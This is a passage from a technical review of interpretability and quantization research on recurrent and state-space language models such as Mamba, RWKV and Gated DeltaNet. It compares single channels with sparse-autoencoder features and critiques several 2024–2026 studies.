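In *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think*, Nazari, Tumma and colleagues (2026) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models with different kinds of sequence mixing but the same surrounding design and training recipe. They then rounded the weights and activations to 4 bits. The table shows how much the rounding raised perplexity on WikiText-2, with and without rotations. All four models normalise their queries and keys.

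| Sequence mixing | No rotation | Residual stream rotated | Inner MLP vector rotated | Both, plus input to the out projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 92.3% | 37.8% | 46.5% | 11.1% |
| Linear attention, no decay | 111.4% | 48.1% | 54.0% | 12.5% |
| One decay per head | 56.6% | 40.3% | 24.7% | 11.9% |
| One decay per key channel | 45.0% | 32.6% | 18.3% | 9.3% |

Without rotation, models with decay were damaged much less, and those with separate decays were damaged least. The damage closely followed the kurtosis of the residual stream. Rotating everything removed most of the difference between the models. Separate decays fix the key axes in place, yet the models that used them had weaker outliers in the residual stream, which is evidence against channel-by-channel recurrence as the cause of those outliers.

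This is close to the missing experiment described earlier, because the last two models differ only in whether key channels have separate decays. But both models contain convolutions that favour the axes, and the outliers were measured in the residual stream, not in the key channels.

### Rotating the memory

A recurrent model that stores its memory in few bits has to round it again after every token. Nazari and colleagues found that rotating the key channels reduced the error from a single rounding but could increase the error that built up over many tokens, especially at low precision. Errors can enlarge the biggest values in the memory, which makes the next rounding coarser and adds more error. When they set the rounding scales from a full-precision copy of the memory, most of the extra error disappeared.

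Some damage remained in Qwen-3.5, whose recurrent layers have one decay per head. Without rotation, the rounding errors often lay in directions that the queries hardly used, and rotation spread them into directions that the queries used more. These key axes are another example of axes that are statistically special even though the recurrence does not fix them.

When all the key channels in a head share one decay, applying the same rotation to the queries and keys leaves the result unchanged. *LinQuant* (2026) adds such rotations to *SSDi8*, a method for running Mamba-2's scan in 8-bit arithmetic. When each key channel has its own decay, *LinQuant* has to apply the decays before rotating.

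Nazari and colleagues' own method, LoReS, does not rotate the memory. It gives each value channel its own scale and rounds up or down at random, so errors tend to cancel over time. Each cell shows accuracy on MMLU-Pro, then on the mathematics competition AIME.

| Precision | Qwen-3.5 9B | Nemotron-H 8B | Kimi Linear 48B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unquantized | 82.6% / 82.3% | 70.6% / 51.2% | 70.3% / 63.6% |
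| 8-bit memory only | 82.2% / 79.5% | 70.1% / 48.4% | 70.2% / 62.6% |
| 8-bit weights, activations and memory | 82.2% / 78.6% | 70.1% / 49.5% | 69.7% / 63.6% |
| 4-bit weights, the rest 8-bit | 80.1% / 70.9% | 67.0% / 41.0% | 65.5% / 55.2% |

Most of the loss comes from the 4-bit weights. AIME answers are also the longest, so errors in the memory have more time to build up.

Keeping the original axes also makes it possible to store slow channels more precisely than fast ones, which helps because errors persist in slow channels and fade quickly in fast ones. A rotation would mix the two kinds of channel. In Kimi Linear, Nazari and colleagues stored the slowest half of the key channels in 6 bits and the rest in 4. The typical prediction error rose by 0.006 nats, compared with 0.005 when all the key channels had 6 bits and 0.056 when they all had 4.

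### Channels that can be rotated but not removed

A successful rotation shows that the next matrix doesn't need large values on one particular axis. The channel may still have had a role, because the rotated vector contains everything the channel carried.

In Nazari and colleagues' model with standard attention and unnormalised queries and keys, one residual-stream channel was very large and nearly constant across tokens. Removing it from the input to attention raised perplexity by 2,765%, but replacing it with its average raised perplexity by only 7.9%. The attention layers therefore used the channel mainly as a constant. Unlike removing the channel, rotating the residual stream keeps that constant and spreads it over many coordinates.

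In a model with separate decays and the delta rule, removing the largest channel raised perplexity by 9.9%, and replacing that channel with its average raised perplexity by 1.7%. This doesn't mean that recurrent models in general can do without their outliers, because Nazari and colleagues removed a single channel, and only from the input to sequence mixing, so the MLPs in their models could still read it. Pierro and Abreu removed all the outliers from the input to every block, which did far more damage.

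## Are single channels as readable as learned dictionary features?

Ablation can show that a model depends on a channel, but not what the channel represents. Researchers looking for readable units in Mamba have mostly trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs), including some on the recurrent memory and some on DNA models, so there is much more evidence about dictionary features than about single channels. *Towards Universality* examined both kinds of unit by checking how well each matches its counterpart in a Transformer.

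### Matching features between Pythia and Mamba

In that study, Wang and colleagues asked whether Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M learn the same features. Both models learned from the Pile and split text into the same tokens. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each layer, which gave 12 dictionaries for Pythia and 24 for Mamba. They then ran both models on a million tokens and scored each Pythia feature i by its best match in Mamba:

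match(i) = maxⱼ corr(vᵢ, vⱼ)

Here vᵢ lists the feature's activations on all the tokens, corr is the correlation, and j runs over every feature in all 24 Mamba dictionaries. A score of 1 means that some Mamba feature's activations are perfectly correlated with the Pythia feature's.

Each Pythia feature has 589,824 candidate matches, so even unrelated features would produce some fairly high scores. To measure this effect, Wang and colleagues repeated the search with random features that were active as rarely as the real ones. The random features' average match would exceed 0.196 less than 1% of the time.

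To estimate how high the scores could realistically go, the researchers also matched Pythia with a second Pythia trained from a different random seed, and then matched two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia.

| Experiment | Mamba | Second Pythia | Second SAEs, same Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| Dictionaries twice as large | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 |
| SAEs that keep only the top k features | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 |
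| Computer code as the test text | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
| OpenWebText (web pages) as the test text | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 |

Wang and colleagues gave the OpenWebText numbers as their main result in an earlier version of the paper. In every row, switching to Mamba lowers the match only slightly more than changing Pythia's random seed does. Even two sets of SAEs trained on the same model match imperfectly, so some of the mismatch comes from the SAEs rather than the models.

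The average also depends on how simple the features are. More than a quarter of Pythia's features have a match above 0.95, and most of these respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Features with more abstract themes usually score between 0.3 and 0.8, because two features can share a theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it. In one such pair, GPT-4o described the Pythia feature as responding to specific kinds of intellectual works, and the Mamba feature as responding to long words related to books, videos and events.

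Most features below about 0.2 had no pattern the researchers could recognise. They also asked GPT-4o to rate the features' complexity and consistency, but its ratings explained only 29% of the variation in human ratings for complexity and 17% for consistency. The link between good matches and readability is therefore less certain than the matches themselves.

### What the channel comparison shows

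Wang and colleagues ran the same search on individual units, matching Pythia's MLP neurons with Mamba's inner activations just after SiLU. The matches averaged 0.291, against 0.078 for a random baseline. Fewer than 15% of the neurons had a match above 0.4, while over 55% of the SAE features had one above 0.7. The earlier version of the paper, which lacked the random baseline, concluded that the neurons show "almost" no sign of similarity. The similarity is weak, but the baseline shows that it is well above chance.

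This result measures whether a neuron in Pythia has a counterpart in Mamba, not whether a person can understand either unit, so it isn't evidence that Mamba's channels are unreadable. A Mamba channel that responded only to chess would be readable, but it would have no counterpart if Pythia had no single neuron for chess.

Units can also match poorly even when the two models represent the same concepts. Suppose a Pythia neuron responds to French and to dates, while a Mamba channel responds to French and to chess. If the three topics are equally rare and never overlap, the two units have a correlation of about 0.5. If each unit responded to ten such topics and the two shared only one, the correlation would be about 0.1. A low score is therefore consistent with polysemantic units or with readable units that represent different things.

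The comparison with SAE features is uneven in other ways:

- The SAE features come from the residual stream, while the channels belong to the wider vector inside each block. The experiment doesn't compare two ways of describing the same activations.
- A Pythia feature has 589,824 candidates, but a neuron has only 36,864 if the search covers one inner vector per Mamba layer. Mamba applies SiLU to both the scan's input and the gate, and "post-SiLU activations" could mean either or both.
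- SAE training makes features sparse, while nothing in Mamba's training directly does this for channels.

There is also no result comparing neurons in two Pythias trained with different seeds. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that found only 1% to 5% of neurons were universal across Transformers with different starting weights. Weak matches are therefore common for individual units, and Mamba's channels may match no worse than Transformer neurons do.

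Another useful control would be to rotate the channels randomly. When de Varda and colleagues rotated residual-stream channels this way, the correlations between models fell only slightly. Inner channels may behave differently, but an average correlation near 0.29 could arise even if the channel axes had no special meaning.

### Features in RWKV

Wang and colleagues repeated the feature matching with RWKV-169M, a version of RWKV-4. Each row of the table gives the average best match for one model's features in the other two models.

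| Features from | Match in Pythia | Match in Mamba | Match in RWKV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | – | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.74 | – | 0.71 |
| RWKV | 0.49 | 0.55 | – |

Most of the features of Pythia and Mamba have reasonable matches in RWKV, but RWKV's features match less well with those of the other two models. The researchers suggest that the lower scores may come from how RWKV's SAEs were trained or from unknown factors. Mamba's features have better matches in Pythia than Pythia's have in Mamba, which the researchers attribute to Mamba having more simple features.

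RWKV would also be a good model for comparing features with residual-stream channels, because its token shift fixes the axes of the residual stream. The SAE's input could be the same channels that its features are compared with. Wang and colleagues didn't make this comparison.

### How Mamba continues a repeated sequence

Models can have similar features but compute differently, so Wang and colleagues also studied how Mamba handles induction. In this task, a text contains token A followed by token B, and when A appears again, the model should predict B. The team used path patching, which replaces an activation with its value from a different text and lets the change spread only along chosen routes. They measured the change in B's logit, the score the model uses to compute B's probability.

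Replacing layer 17's memory just before the second A had the largest effect, lowering B's logit by 8.1 to 10.2, depending on the distance between the two As. The same replacement in layer 20 lowered it by 0.7 to 2.0, and in most other layers it had little effect.

The researchers then traced how the information entered layer 17's memory. Only changing the scan's input at the token after B had a large effect, lowering the logit by 9.1 to 16.8. That input contains information about both A and B because the short convolution mixes each token with the few before it. Changing what the convolution received from either A or B also lowered the logit by at least 8.

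A Transformer solves this task with two attention heads, one that looks at the previous token and an induction head that uses the result. In Mamba, the convolution replaces the first head and the scan replaces the second. But the convolution already has access to both A and B when the model reads B, so Mamba could store the pair one token earlier than it does. Wang and colleagues call this delay "off by one". They don't know what causes it, and they found it again in a task where the model must work out which of two people receives an object. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) studies that task in Mamba-370M and gives initial evidence that tools for tracing such circuits work well on Mamba.

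The induction experiments replace whole vectors, so they don't show whether a few of layer 17's 1,536 inner channels store the pair or all of them do. They do suggest a problem for anyone trying to read a single channel. If a channel stores B one token late, its strongest activations fall on whatever token follows B. Someone who looks only at those tokens might see no pattern, even though the channel has a clear meaning.

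### A second comparison of Mamba and Pythia

In September 2026, a second study reported even closer agreement between the two kinds of model. Nagaraj, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, compared SAE features from the middle layers of Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They recorded only whether each feature was active, then measured

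overlap = (tokens where both are active) / (tokens where at least one is active)

For 99.98% of Mamba's features, the best overlap with a Pythia feature was above 0.35, which the paper counts as aligned. The paper took that cut-off from the data, where the best overlaps ranged from 0.234 to 0.412, rather than setting it in advance. If two features are each active on 100 tokens, an overlap of 0.35 means they share only about 52.

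The study also has no baseline for how much overlap to expect by chance, which depends on how often features are active. Two unrelated features that are each active on 52% of tokens would reach an overlap of 0.35. No pair overlapped by more than 0.412, which is surprising because Wang and colleagues found so many nearly perfect matches between single-token features. The 99.98% figure therefore adds little to Wang and colleagues' result.

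Nagaraj and colleagues also suggest that Mamba's limited memory forces it to combine unrelated formatting patterns in the same unit. Their evidence is one pair of features. The Mamba feature responds to times in tables, slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and capital letters in a Spanish film title. Its closest match in Pythia responds only to the line break after a time in a table.

The paper calls the Mamba unit a neuron, but it is a dictionary feature, so the example isn't direct evidence about channels. The difference could also come from the SAEs, because Mamba's dictionary has 12,288 features and Pythia's has 32,768. A smaller dictionary has fewer features to cover the same variety of text, so each feature may combine more patterns. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge this problem and present the idea as a hypothesis.

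### Looking for direct tests of channels

To test readability directly, a researcher would show a person or a language model the texts on which a channel is most active, ask for a description, and check whether that description predicts the channel's activity on new texts. No published study seems to do this for single channels in a Mamba or RWKV language model. The closest studies either use a different kind of data or test something other than readability.

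In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) examined single channels in a six-layer Mamba trained on stock market data. They asked whether the step sizes of the 512 inner channels in each layer reflect the state of the market (rising, falling or moving sideways). An earlier version of the study reported that 497 to 512 of the channels did, but the researchers withdrew that claim after finding that their setup had leaked the answers into the model.

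Even among the channels that counted as selective, the state of the market explained on average only about 3% of the variation in step size once the leaks were removed. The original count also relied on statistical significance, which is a poor guide in large samples. The dataset has about 206,500 text-like sequences of daily prices and other indicators. If these were independent, a correlation of 0.005 would be significant at the usual 5% level, so almost any channel could appear to carry information.

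SAE features did no better. In the original setup, a classifier that used them identified the market's state perfectly, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 1.00. This was possible because an extra training task had taught the model the market labels, and because three of its inputs had also been used to define those labels. Without that task and those inputs, the score fell to 0.398, compared with 0.435 for a simple classifier on the raw inputs and 0.364 for SAE features from an untrained Mamba. The model also had no skill at predicting returns on new data, so it may have learned little about the market that either kind of unit could represent. The result doesn't show that channels in a good language model would be equally uninformative.

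Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, tested the causal effects of small units in a language model. They argue that state space models lack the explicit neurons of Transformers, so they study "activation subspaces" instead. They count 768 of these in Mamba-130M, the same as the number of residual-stream channels, so the subspaces appear to be single coordinates. They set 668 of them to zero one at a time in layer 20, and in 435 cases the accuracy of next-token predictions fell by at least 2%. This measures how much the model relies on a unit, not how readable the unit is.

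Mohan and colleagues also report that information about a token's position is spread over units 128, 256, 384, 512 and 640. If these are single coordinates, the regular spacing is suspicious, because the numbering of residual-stream channels is arbitrary in Mamba and there is no obvious reason for training to favour multiples of 128. The spacing may come from how the researchers processed the activations.

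### Feed-forward units in Transformers

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that units in a transformer's original axes can be nearly as readable as SAE features. It tested the inner units of feed-forward layers (MLPs). A language model described the texts that activated a unit, then used its description to predict whether the unit would be active on other texts. The scores below are for a middle layer of each model, and a perfect score is 1.

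| Units | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.782 | 0.817 |
| Feed-forward units | 0.710 | 0.751 |
| Feed-forward units, only the 10 largest kept per token | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Feed-forward units in an untrained model | 0.679 | 0.656 |

SAE features score 0.103 above the untrained model (last row) in Gemma and 0.161 above it in Llama, while ordinary feed-forward units score only 0.031 and 0.095 above it, respectively. Feed-forward units are nearly as readable as SAE features by raw score, but their advantage over untrained units is much smaller, especially in Gemma.

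Keeping only the 10 largest units per token almost closes the gap, but it discards most of the layer's output. In Gemma, those 10 units account for 16% of the variation in that output, compared with 70% for the SAE. Feed-forward units did better on other tests. For example, SAEs were more likely to split one simple concept, such as words beginning with S, across several features.

A manual check gave closer results. One of the researchers looked at the top ten texts for 50 units of each kind and found a clear pattern in 14 feed-forward units and 15 SAE features. The sample was small, and the only judge wasn't fully blind to the source, since in a separate task they recognised feed-forward units 86% of the time from the size and variability of their activations.

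The methods can get similar scores but find different concepts. Ye and colleagues compared Gemma's feed-forward units with the features of a transcoder for the same layer. About two thirds of the transcoder's features had no similar unit. These features may represent concepts that the layer spreads over several units, or patterns that come from the transcoder rather than the layer.

### Why Mamba's channels may be different

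These results may not carry over to Mamba, because readability seems to depend strongly on how often a unit is active. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested this by training Transformers in which only the top k neurons could be active. Its test for a single neuron resembles the one above, except that half of the examples activate the neuron, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | Average score of 100 neurons |
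|---|---|
| Sparse model | 0.866 |
| Ordinary model of the same width | 0.667 |
| Ordinary model with the same prediction error | 0.605 |

Extra width helped a little, but sparsity helped much more. Ye and colleagues note that feed-forward units in ordinary Transformers are already fairly sparse. Mamba's channels may be less sparse, because the scan keeps old content in memory. A state mode with a decay of 0.99 per token still retains 84% of an input 17 tokens later. The channel can then be active on many tokens unrelated to what activated it, unless the read vector C or the gate suppresses its output.

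This also makes a slow channel harder to describe from short examples. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate their SAE features from 17-token excerpts. An excerpt that short could leave out the word that caused a slow channel's activation.

On the other hand, a Mamba block multiplies the scan's output by a gate before the out projection, much as the MLPs in Gemma and Llama multiply each inner unit by a gate. If Mamba has anything like readable neurons, this gated vector is a natural place to look for them. The main difference from an MLP is that the scan's output depends directly on the whole text so far.

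### The missing experiment

A fair comparison would test channels and dictionary features in the same layer and the same vector. The gated vector before Mamba's out projection would be a good choice. In Mamba-130M, it has 1,536 channels per layer, few enough to score every one. The experiment would score four kinds of unit:

- the original channels
- the features of an SAE trained on this vector
- the axes produced by several random rotations of the vector
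- the channels of an untrained Mamba

Fair scoring would need some adjustments. Channels can take large positive or negative values, so each sign should get its own description. A rotation also turns a sparse vector into a dense one, which could lower the scores of the rotated axes regardless of what they represent. Keeping the same number of strongest activations per token for each kind of unit would reduce this problem. The test examples should cover the full range of activations, and the excerpts should be long enough to include the words a slow channel has stored.

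If the original channels scored higher than the rotated axes, individual channels would carry some readable meaning. *Network Dissection* used the same logic for image models. If SAE features scored higher still, much of the readable content would lie in directions that combine several channels. If the channels scored no better than the rotated axes, the architecture would privilege them without making them easier to read.

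The same scores could show whether a channel's memory length affects what it responds to. If the scan sorts information by how long it has to last, the descriptions of slow channels should more often refer to a whole passage, such as its language or genre, while fast channels should respond more to individual words and punctuation.

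## What do dictionaries and subspaces reveal that channels do not?

A learned direction can pick out a concept that a model spreads over many channels. But a direction in Mamba's inner space usually has no single memory length, because it mixes channels whose memories fade at different rates. How much this matters depends on the model's design and on which vector researchers study.

### A feature that turns as it fades

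Suppose a Mamba layer stores a feature equally in two inner channels with half-lives of 7 and 693 tokens, the ends of the initial range for the slowest state modes. Assume the step sizes stay constant and one state mode in each channel holds the content. The stored vector starts with length 1, at 45 degrees to both channel axes.

| Tokens since the write | Fast channel | Slow channel | Angle from the original direction | Amount along the original direction |
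|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0° | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 18° | 0.75 |
| 34 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 43° | 0.50 |
| 693 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 45° | 0.25 |

The last column shows how much a later matrix tuned to the original direction would recover. This amount halves in 34 tokens but takes another 659 to halve again, so no single half-life describes it.

The same feature would appear in this memory in directions up to 45 degrees apart. An SAE trained on the memory might represent it with two dictionary features, one along the original direction and one along the slow channel, and a reader could mistake these for two concepts. Reporting how a direction's squared weights divide among half-lives would help prevent this mistake. In this example, half the total is on the channel with the 7-token half-life and half is on the channel with the 693-token half-life.

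Directions in the residual stream don't turn this way or have a memory length, because each token has its own residual vector and nothing in it decays. If a residual feature stays active for 100 tokens, some layer has probably carried the information forward, but the direction alone doesn't show which inner channels did so.

### Dictionary atoms shaped like memory writes

Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, trained dictionaries directly on recurrent memory. The main experiments use Qwen3.5-0.8B, whose Gated DeltaNet layers have one decay per head. Each head's memory is a table of 128 key channels by 128 value channels, or 16,384 numbers. Apart from decay and correction, each token adds

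write[i,j] = βₜ · kₜ[i] · vₜ[j]

All rows of such a write are multiples of one another, so it has rank 1.

An ordinary SAE would flatten the memory into a list and learn directions of 16,384 numbers each. The rows of such a direction wouldn't have to be proportional, so it could combine up to 128 different writes. It might describe the accumulated memory well, but it couldn't replace a single token's write.

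WriteSAE gives each dictionary direction, which Young calls an atom, the same form as a write:

atom[i,j] = a[i] · c[j]

An atom has a key part a and a value part c, with 256 numbers in total. Restricting atoms to this rank-1 form raised the error in reconstructing the memory by only 4% to 8% in layers 1 and 9, but by 75% in layer 17. Some of what layer 17 stores evidently doesn't break down easily into a few rank-1 pieces.

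Young describes a few atoms by the texts that activate them. One responds to delimiters next to list numbers, and another to pieces of names that the text has just introduced. Each atom can involve all the key and value channels of a head, so these patterns may not appear in any single channel.

### Replacing a write with an atom

To test whether the atoms affect the model's predictions, Young removed a token's write, inserted the most active atom at its learned strength, and let the model continue. The table shows how much this changed the predictions, in nats of KL divergence (0 means no change). The numbers are medians for one head in each layer.

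| Layer | Learned atom inserted | Write deleted | Random atom inserted | Learned atom better than deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

The atom beat deletion at 92.4% of the 4,851 positions. That is good evidence that its direction matters, since a random atom did worse than deletion. But judging by the medians, the atom undid only about 63% of the damage from deletion in layer 9 and less than 30% in the other two layers. One reason may be that the SAE normally uses 32 atoms at once to represent the memory, while the test uses only one.

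The size of the damage is also puzzling. Deleting one write in layer 9 typically shifted the predictions by 1.09 nats, but in another test, deleting every activation of the atoms that most resemble the model's own writes raised the prediction error by only 0.005 bits per token.

Young ran the replacement test on several other models. The last column shows the result for an ordinary SAE after Young reduced its reconstruction of the memory to the largest rank-1 component.

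| Model | Decay | WriteSAE atom better than deletion | Ordinary SAE better than deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | One per head | 91.3% | 91.4% |
| Mamba-2 370M | One per head | 82.9% | 76.3% |
| RWKV-7 1.5B | One per key channel | 45.3% | 47.8% |
| DeltaNet 1.3B | None | 48.3% | – |
| Qwen3.5-4B | One per head | 48% | – |

A larger test on Mamba-2 gave 88.1%. In the other three models, atoms did no better than deletion. The special shape of the atoms improved the result only in Mamba-2. In the small Qwen model, an ordinary SAE did equally well once Young converted its output to rank 1.

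Young attributes differences between models to the form of their writes, and classifies the updates of Mamba-2 and GLA as diagonal. But according to their equations, both models add a rank-1 product of two vectors, as Gated DeltaNet does, though without its correction step.

In DeltaNet, replacement failed even though the best-matching atoms were almost parallel to real writes, with a median cosine similarity of 0.997. In the small Qwen model, the similarity was only 0.26, and atoms with almost no similarity to real writes worked nearly as well as the others (89.0% against 91.4%). Young suggests that DeltaNet's memory, which has no decay, depends more on its accumulated history than on the latest write.

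### How an atom changes with time

In a head with a single decay, each step shrinks the whole atom by one factor, so the atom keeps its direction and has a well-defined decay. Choosing atoms over channels therefore loses no information about memory length in Mamba-2. In Gated DeltaNet, the correction step can also change the atom's key part, but Young notes that this effect is small when the key part is nearly perpendicular to later keys.

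When each key channel has its own decay, as in GLA, the key part of an atom changes direction as it decays, while the value part keeps its direction. This is why a query in the earlier example could retrieve a value stored under a perpendicular key. In the original Mamba, each state mode of each channel has its own decay, so an atom generally also stops being rank-1.

Uneven fading could help explain the failure in RWKV-7, the only model in the table with a decay for each key channel. But Qwen3.5-4B, which has one decay per head, also failed, so uneven fading can't be the only problem. A better test would use a version of Gated DeltaNet that differs only in having a separate decay for each key channel, such as Kimi Delta Attention.

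### What inserting a direction does to the output

Young also derived a formula for the effect of adding an atom to the memory of a Gated DeltaNet head. The change in a token's logit at a later position t is approximately

change ≈ G · (a · qₜ) · (c · u)

where G is mainly the product of the decays since the insertion, qₜ is the later query, and u is the direction in value space that raises that token's logit. An atom thus affects the output only if a later query matches its key part and its value part favours the token.

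The formula fits closely, with a reported median R² of 0.98. But according to the appendix, G was fitted separately for each combination of prompt, atom and token, which makes a close fit much easier to achieve, although Young describes the formula as having no fitted parameters. In a separate test with 2,000 insertions, the formula predicted the direction of the change 84.6% of the time but predicted its size poorly, with a correlation of 0.16.

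Writing a chosen direction at three consecutive positions, at three times the strength of the model's own writes, could change the generated text. In one of four groups of 300 trials, the target tokens, which the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, appeared in every 20-token continuation, up from a third. The average over all four groups rose from 8.3% to 25%, so target tokens in the other three never appeared. Young calculated the direction from the model's output weights, not from the dictionary, so the result shows that the memory can be steered but provides little evidence about the atoms. The same kind of edit had no effect in Mamba-2.

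Young did use dictionary features in a test on Qwen3.5-4B. Amplifying those most active at sentence boundaries reduced the number of line breaks per 400 tokens from 16.8 to 11.2, while amplifying random features twice as strongly raised the number to 19.0. A similar attempt to change how often the model used capitalised words failed.

Atoms also lack the fixed identity of channels. Key channel 20 of a given model is the same unit for every researcher, but an atom is specific to one dictionary. When Young retrained the dictionary on the same model from a different random seed, fewer than 1% of the atoms had a close match.

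### Biological features in Evo 2

Researchers can check whether a DNA model's features match the labels that biologists have already given many stretches of DNA, so they don't have to rely on a person's or a language model's description of each feature.

In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe Evo 2, a model that predicts DNA one letter at a time and comes in two sizes, with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters. It uses StripedHyena 2, which combines attention with three kinds of Hyena-type convolution and shares filters within groups of channels. The larger version was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, and both can process up to a million letters at once.

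The company Goodfire trained SAEs on several layers of the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. *Interpreting Evo 2* reports that the team concentrated on layer 26 of 32, a convolutional layer, because it had the most interesting biological features on first inspection. The SAE keeps only the strongest activations across a batch of DNA letters, so some letters can use more features than others. Goodfire trained it on an even mix of DNA from organisms with cell nuclei, such as plants and animals, and organisms without them, such as bacteria.

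Some of the features mark coding regions, which contain the instructions for proteins, or the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes. Others respond to genes for RNA molecules that help build proteins, or to prophages, which are viral genomes embedded in bacterial DNA. A few track the shape of the resulting protein. In a region of the *E. coli* genome, features for two common folding patterns, alpha helices and beta sheets, lined up with the structure that AlphaFold 3 predicted for the protein. Evo 2 was trained only on DNA, so it must have learned some of these regularities from the sequence.

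Goodfire scored the features against existing annotations with a version of the F1 score, which is high only if a feature covers most of the labelled regions and is rarely active elsewhere. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* displays top-ranked features on 100 bacterial genomes and reports that many of these features have very high scores. Mukherjee's *contrastive feature search* points out that the Evo 2 team labelled features in an unusual order, starting from a known concept and searching for a feature to match it, instead of starting from a feature and working out what it meant.

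This approach avoids vague descriptions, but it can find only concepts that biologists have already labelled. Also, the best match among thousands of features will look better on the data used for the search than on new data.

An outside test suggests that the prophage feature does detect prophages, but inconsistently. In *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, the feature was active in the right regions of some genomes, but in others it was noisy or responded to unrelated DNA. Its average score was 0.636, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, so the single dictionary feature did almost as well.

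Goodfire's overview compares the features with annotations but not with the layer's own channels, so it doesn't show whether a single channel could do as well. That comparison would take little compute. The layer is 4,096 channels wide, according to *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering*, in which another group trained SAEs on the same layer. One could score each channel against the same annotations, treating positive and negative values separately, and do the same for randomly rotated axes. Each kind of unit would need the same number of candidates, since a larger dictionary has more chances to contain a good match.

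Even this comparison might not test the channels that have their own filters, because the 4,096 numbers appear to be the layer's output, which a full matrix has already mixed. A prophage feature found there has no filter length, and it could combine information from short, medium and long filters in many layers. Researchers would have to trace the feature back to the inner channels to find out which filters contribute to it.

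Steering is at an early stage. Goodfire found first signs that features can guide Evo 2 towards new protein structures, but steering it was much harder than steering a language model.

### Are "activation subspaces" really subspaces?

Mohan and colleagues ablated 668 units of Mamba-130M one at a time and used the results to choose which units to amplify. To find a layer through which information passes in an unusual way, they first split the model's weights into sparsely used components and measured how evenly each layer relied on them. This measure peaked in layer 20.

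Within that layer, they summarised each text as a weighted sum of its hidden vectors:

s = Σₜ wₜ · hₜ

The weights wₜ come from attention-like matrices of the kind Ali and colleagues derived, averaged over channels. The researchers call an entry of s "delta-sensitive", after the step size, if it varies strongly from text to text. But they select entries without changing the step size, so an entry could also qualify because its input varies. The criterion also isn't very selective, since 668 of the 768 entries passed.

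The researchers multiplied by 5 the 435 entries whose removal had lowered accuracy by more than 2%, and by 2 another 155 whose removal had made little difference. They left 78 alone because removing them had improved accuracy. The method therefore amplifies 590 of 768 entries, or 77%, which is close to the whole layer.

As noted earlier, these units appear to be single coordinates of a 768-channel vector, and the paper numbers them from 0 to 767. The scan, however, acts on 1,536 inner channels. If the vector is the block's output, each coordinate c is

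out[c] = Σ_d Wᵒ[c,d] · y[d] · SiLU(z[d])

so it is an axis of the output and, at the same time, a mixed direction in the inner space. It generally combines channels with many different half-lives. The method therefore can't show whether slow or fast channels produce its effect, even though it sets out to find units linked to the step size.

### What amplifying them does

Mohan and colleagues report an average improvement of 8.27% across five models and six benchmarks, without adjusting the method to each task. The longer version of the paper gives the same average for seven models. In Mamba-130M, accuracy rose from 84% to 92% at finding a hidden sentence and from 60% to 74% on Pathfinder, a long-sequence test.

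Other results in the paper are hard to reconcile with this:

- For Mamba, the average gain across the six benchmarks is 23.32%, but the largest gain on any of them is 17.5%. The two figures may use different units.
- The 17.5% gain is on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Yet in a control experiment on the same test, amplifying the chosen units left accuracy at 72.5%, exactly where it had started.
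- Removing most of the chosen units individually lowered accuracy, but removing them as a group raised it from 63.5% to 78%.

In the control experiment, amplifying random units in layer 20 lowered accuracy to 67%, and amplifying all the units in that layer equally lowered it to 61.5%. Amplifying the selected units did less harm, which suggests that the choice of units matters, but the experiment doesn't show that amplifying them helps.

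The choice of multiplier also depends on small differences in accuracy. On the tuning data, a factor of 5 raised accuracy from 47.0% to 48.5%, a factor of 2 raised it to 47.4%, and a factor of 1.5 lowered it to 43.0%. There is no obvious reason why a factor of 1.5 would lower accuracy when larger factors raise it, so the measurements may be too noisy to support a gain of 1.5 points.

The researchers trace the bottleneck to the offsets b that set each channel's usual step size, and describe the resulting time scale as shared across the layer. But in Mamba, each inner channel has its own offset. Comparing the offsets in layer 20 with those in neighbouring layers would show whether the channels in layer 20 have unusually similar half-lives.

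As a further check, Mohan and colleagues trained a modified model, Stable-Mamba, from scratch. It runs three scans in parallel with starting decays of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.98, which correspond to half-lives of about 2, 7 and 34 tokens. Stable-Mamba outperformed the original on most long-text tests, but it also has sparse attention, extra gates and several other changes. The researchers didn't test these changes separately, so we can't attribute the improvement to the additional timescales or to the removal of a bottleneck.
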